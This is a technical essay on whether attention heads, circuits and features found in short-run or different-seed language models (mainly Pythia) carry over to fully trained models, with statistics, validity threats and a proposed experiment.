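Comparisons between full runs of the same size provide a baseline. Suppose a researcher matches heads by function and finds that the copy's circuit has an overlap of 0.4 with the full model's. If two full runs also have an overlap of 0.4, the copy represents the full model as well as a second full run would. If two full runs have an overlap of 0.8, the shorter training has changed the circuit. A researcher who compares only one copy with one full model can't tell which case applies.

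The search itself adds noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three independent runs of an automatic circuit search under each of five conditions. In Pythia 160M, 71% of the connections common to all five conditions turned up in all three searches, compared with only 1% of the connections specific to one condition. Someone who searched the copy once and the full model once could easily mistake this noise for an effect of short training. However, the common connections accounted for most of the circuit's performance. Across five models, they gave the correct token 72–107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it.

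Researchers who use small runs to choose training data mostly shrink the model and the data in proportion, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), so that the small model is neither under- nor overtrained for its size. A short-run copy keeps the full model's size, so training a copy of Pythia 1B on 2% of the data would cut the tokens per parameter from about 300 to 6. Keeping the ratio at 300 with that little data would require a model of about 20 million parameters, but the smallest Pythia models have other problems, such as getting worse late in training.

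### Fifty runs of Pythia

The best evidence on variation between full runs comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of fifty runs including the five existing models. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

Average benchmark accuracy varied little between seeds of the same size, but the answers to individual questions varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

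κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *c* is the share expected by chance. With four equally common answers, *c* is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions. Two fully trained models with different random seeds had a kappa of about 0.5.

A checkpoint at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, also had a kappa of about 0.5 with the final checkpoint of its own run. It therefore predicted the finished model's individual answers about as well as a separate full run did, and only later checkpoints predicted them better.

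Models trained from different seeds agreed most at around step 1,000, with a kappa of about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were giving the same wrong default answers at that point. Short-run copies can therefore agree with one another more than fully trained models do, and their agreement is weak evidence that the fully trained models behave the same way.

The team also trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities. In models of every size, this information appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The probes' scores over training correlated at 0.99 between model sizes, partly because all the curves rise in the same period. Larger models still ended with higher scores, so a small model is a better guide to when such information appears than to how much of it a larger model will hold.

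Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, the same two runs whose grammar circuits changed after loss spikes, were the only runs with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To find when they began to differ from the others, the researchers computed statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their overall size and variance, and used them to sort checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their benchmark scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state.

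The time each 410M run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy. States defined on models with 31 to 160 million parameters accounted for almost as much. But there were only ten runs, so these high figures mostly show that the states separate the two bad runs from the other eight. The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction. A copy trained for 3,000 steps would have ended long before either loss spike.

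Some skills vary more between seeds than average accuracy suggests. Using the same five sizes and ten seeds, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that certain skills appear abruptly when the model learns the attention patterns they need, and that the timing differs by seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that near the scale at which a skill emerges, models trained with some seeds learn it while others fail entirely. Its experiments on large language models avoided repeated pretraining by resetting only the upper layer of trained models and continuing training from there, so they probably don't capture all the variation between full runs.

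If 30% of short-run copies learn a skill, one copy has a 70% chance of lacking it, but the chance that five copies all lack it is only 17%. Failing to find a mechanism in one copy is therefore poor evidence that the full model lacks it.

### Which attention heads recur

Benchmark scores don't show whether two runs have the same heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads directly. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer from scratch, with 50 seeds for each kind with two, four or eight layers and five for each kind with twelve. For every head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other run:

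*S*ᵢ = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ sim(*i*, *j*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of runs, and sim is the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of head *i* and head *j* of run *n*, averaged over 100 prompts. The arbitrary numbering of heads doesn't matter because the search covers every head in the layer.

In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and scores fell as prompts got longer.

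A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a particular head recurs. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, so almost any of them has a close match, and several can match the same head. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive and have fewer possible matches. The lower scores there probably reflect both this and real differences between runs.

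Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues tried AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It made heads more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, and left perplexity almost unchanged. A researcher training a copy should therefore use the full model's optimizer and weight decay, even if another setting gives the same loss.

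The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the residual stream measure ignores rotations of the whole activation space. Still, the result helps explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions. Unstable heads could still be important. In later layers, removing them tended to do relatively more damage, but the correlations were small and noisy.

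All these models were trained only briefly, on 2 billion tokens for those with up to eight layers and 9 billion for the twelve-layer ones. Those trained with the baseline settings also had a constant learning rate. The study therefore measures how much models differ from one another after short runs, and their heads could become more or less alike with further training.

When a head forms is more consistent than where it forms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Strong previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000 in all four sizes. The curves for different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average within a size and 0.95 between sizes. But in Pythia 14M, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

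The high correlations come from a coarse measurement. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints were at or before step 1,000, so fairly large differences in timing after that would hardly show. Larger models also developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found that four seeds of another small model had developmental curves of much the same shape but slightly different stage boundaries.

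### The same early failure in a retrained model

The name-prediction study gives a more detailed example. The second 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin studied, which has the same architecture as the official one, also went through a stage of preferring the repeated name:

| | Official 160M | Retrained 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,850 |
| Steps between checkpoints at that stage | 1,000 | 50 |
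| Heads found to favour the wrong name | 21 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Gain in logit difference from averaging out those heads | +0.804 | +0.180 |
| Rise in a name's logit when the heads read it instead | +2.26 | +0.55 |

The difference in timing may be smaller than it looks, because the official model's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and its true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

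The behaviour replicated well in nine other full runs, where accuracy also fell below chance, to lows between 14.7% and 36.3%. The lows were 27–36% in the three runs that changed only the starting weights, 19–36% in the three that changed only the data order, and 15–31% in the three that changed the overall seed. Changing either the starting weights or the data order can evidently shift the result by several points, but three runs per group are too few to say which matters more. So a low of 20% in a briefly trained copy would be no reason to think that short training had changed the mechanism.

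The broad algorithm also replicated. In both models, heads that copy the repeated name hurt performance before the heads that suppress it began to help. In the retrained model, the copying heads clearly hurt performance by step 1,800, and the suppressing heads clearly helped by step 6,000.

The particular heads did not replicate. Only L8H2 and L11H11 appear in both lists, which is close to the average of 1.75 that random lists of 12 and 21 heads would share. We should expect this when the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The layers also differed, with five heads on the official model's list in layers 3 and 4 and none on the retrained model's list in those layers.

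Averaging out the selected heads had less than a quarter of the effect in the retrained model that it had in the official one, and the evidence that those heads were special was weaker. The official model's 21 heads eventually became helpful as a group, but the retrained model's 12 developed differently.

This comparison matches the two models at the same stage of development, so it tests the effect of retraining, not of a short run. Even so, a list of attention heads from one run would have been useless in the other, though the description of what went wrong would have been mostly right.

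### Proxy models and proxy treatments

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, analyse cheap substitutes for large experiments more generally. They focus on the effect of a change to a model's training recipe:

effect = E[*y*(change) | recipe] − E[*y*(no change) | recipe]

Here *y* is the outcome of interest, and E is the average over the randomness of training. A low-compute experiment can fail in four ways. There may be too few runs to estimate the effect (statistical validity), or something other than the change may have caused the difference (internal validity). The effect may not hold for the recipe of interest (external validity), or the experiment may not measure what the researcher meant to study (construct validity).

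A proxy model is trained with the original recipe but much less compute. Short-run copies are proxies of the kind König and colleagues call under-training, which keeps the number of parameters but reduces the number of tokens. Researchers can train many proxies and control what differs between them, which addresses statistical and internal validity. The main threat is to external validity, and training more proxies doesn't reduce it, so researchers have to check the result at a larger scale.

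Short runs can show the effect of a change to training even when they don't match the outcomes of full runs. For example, a new data source might raise accuracy from 40% to 45% in short runs and from 80% to 85% in full ones. Interpretability experiments that change training and compare outcomes may thus carry over better than a list of components found in a short run. But effects can also disappear with more training. In BERT, a brief attention penalty had a small benefit that did so. A copy also can't show how a mechanism works if its training stops before the mechanism emerges.

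A proxy treatment keeps the full-size model but replaces the change being studied with one that takes less compute. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on sensitive text because they can't repeat its pretraining. They usually repeat the text several times, which increases memorization, and test the model soon afterwards. In pretraining, a model typically trains on each example once and then has time to forget it. Fine-tuning experiments therefore overestimate how much private text a pretrained model will reveal.

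König and colleagues classify this as a threat to construct validity, because the experiment uses the right model but measures a different effect. Developers who rely on its results may give up performance for privacy protection they don't need. The same problem could affect studies of where a model stores text, since the weights that store a passage after ten repetitions may not be those that retain it after one exposure and months of further training. The *Hubble* project avoided this problem by inserting passages during pretraining.

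Similar doubts apply to model organisms, models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so they can test whether interpretability tools detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes 61 such models, made with seven training methods and matched for how strongly they showed the behaviour. Their interpretability depended strongly on the training method, and a more realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret. A tool that succeeds on a cheaply made test model could therefore fail on a behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

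### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

Matching heads by function requires a researcher to know what each head does. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't need a description of either model's algorithm. For two models, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Find each model's circuit for the task, then alter components outside the circuit to make variants. These components don't affect the task, so each variant should still use the original algorithm.
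2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Check whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to B's. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.
4. Do the same for B, then repeat with new variants.

If *s* is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant over *n* rounds, the score, called congruity, is

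congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Each round has two comparisons. If A and B share an algorithm, each comparison should favour a model's own variant about half the time, so *s*/*n* and the score are both close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If 15 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds favour a model's own variant, the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva checked the score against known answers by hand-building six transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list in different ways, and two look for duplicates by counting. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. The different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score can also indicate partial similarity.

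They then applied the test to the name-prediction task. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Pythia 160M counted as equivalent to Pythia 2.8B, which agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found by examining the circuits. On this evidence, a researcher could learn the larger model's algorithm from the smaller one.

The low score between families is harder to interpret because both families use the same three broad steps. It may reflect differences in the heads that carry out those steps, or differences in training data and architecture that have little to do with the task. A more informative test would compare Pythia 160M at step 2,000 with its final checkpoint. The two checkpoints share an architecture and a training run, but only one has a working suppression step, so the score between them should be low.

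The test also requires a circuit for each model and access to both models' activations. It can show that a copy was a good substitute only after the full model has been trained and someone has found its circuit.

### Moving a feature from one model to another

Features may carry over between seeds better than heads do. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses a two-layer transformer and Pythia 70M to argue that separately trained models learn the same features in rotated positions. For example, the directions for "plural" and "past tense" might point east and north in one model and north and west in another, so a quarter turn would line up both pairs. If this is right, a probe from one model should fail when copied into the other but work after the rotation, while findings about particular weights would carry over less well.

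A much larger test gives this idea some support. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred directions from one model to another using a map between their residual streams. They fitted the map on unlabelled prompts and tested 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had 54% of the steering effect of the target model's own direction. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction applies to raised this to 102%. For a direction that indicates whether an answer is correct, the same change raised the share recovered from 16–77% to 88–98%. Control directions recovered at most 1%.

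A researcher could use the same method to move a probe from a short-run copy to the full model, but only if the copy has already learned the feature. This would save the work of collecting labelled examples again. It wouldn't let anyone predict the full model's features before training it, because fitting the map requires running prompts through the full model.

### Few direct tests exist

Most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues point out in their 2026 position paper that we therefore typically don't know whether a circuit exists under another seed or earlier in training. Nobody seems to have published a study that found a circuit in a short-run copy with its own complete learning-rate schedule and then looked for it in the full run.

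The closest studies either vary something other than training length or measure a different outcome. Dahiya and Blondin changed the training run, and Sun and Toneva compared model sizes. The *Hubble* project compared shorter and longer runs, but only on how much text the models memorized.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) analyses four tasks, including name prediction and subject-verb agreement, at the final step of all ten Pythia 160M runs. It also analyses steps 57,000 and 100,000 of the nine newer runs and 28 earlier checkpoints of the original run. These checkpoints are well suited to comparing how much a circuit changes within a run with how much it differs between runs. But they all come from full-length runs, and the earliest checkpoint from the newer runs is already 40% of the way through training.

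The missing test would take fairly little compute at this size. Van der Wal's team released the shuffled training data for each seed and the untrained networks. A researcher could start from the same weights, train on the first 2% of the same data, and compress the whole learning-rate schedule into 3,000 steps. Each copy would differ from its run's step-3,000 checkpoint only in the schedule, and the existing full runs would provide the baseline. Subject-verb agreement would be a good task to try first, because Pythia models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters had learned it by step 2,000. Name prediction would be riskier, because at step 3,000 the official 160M model was only just losing its preference for the wrong name.
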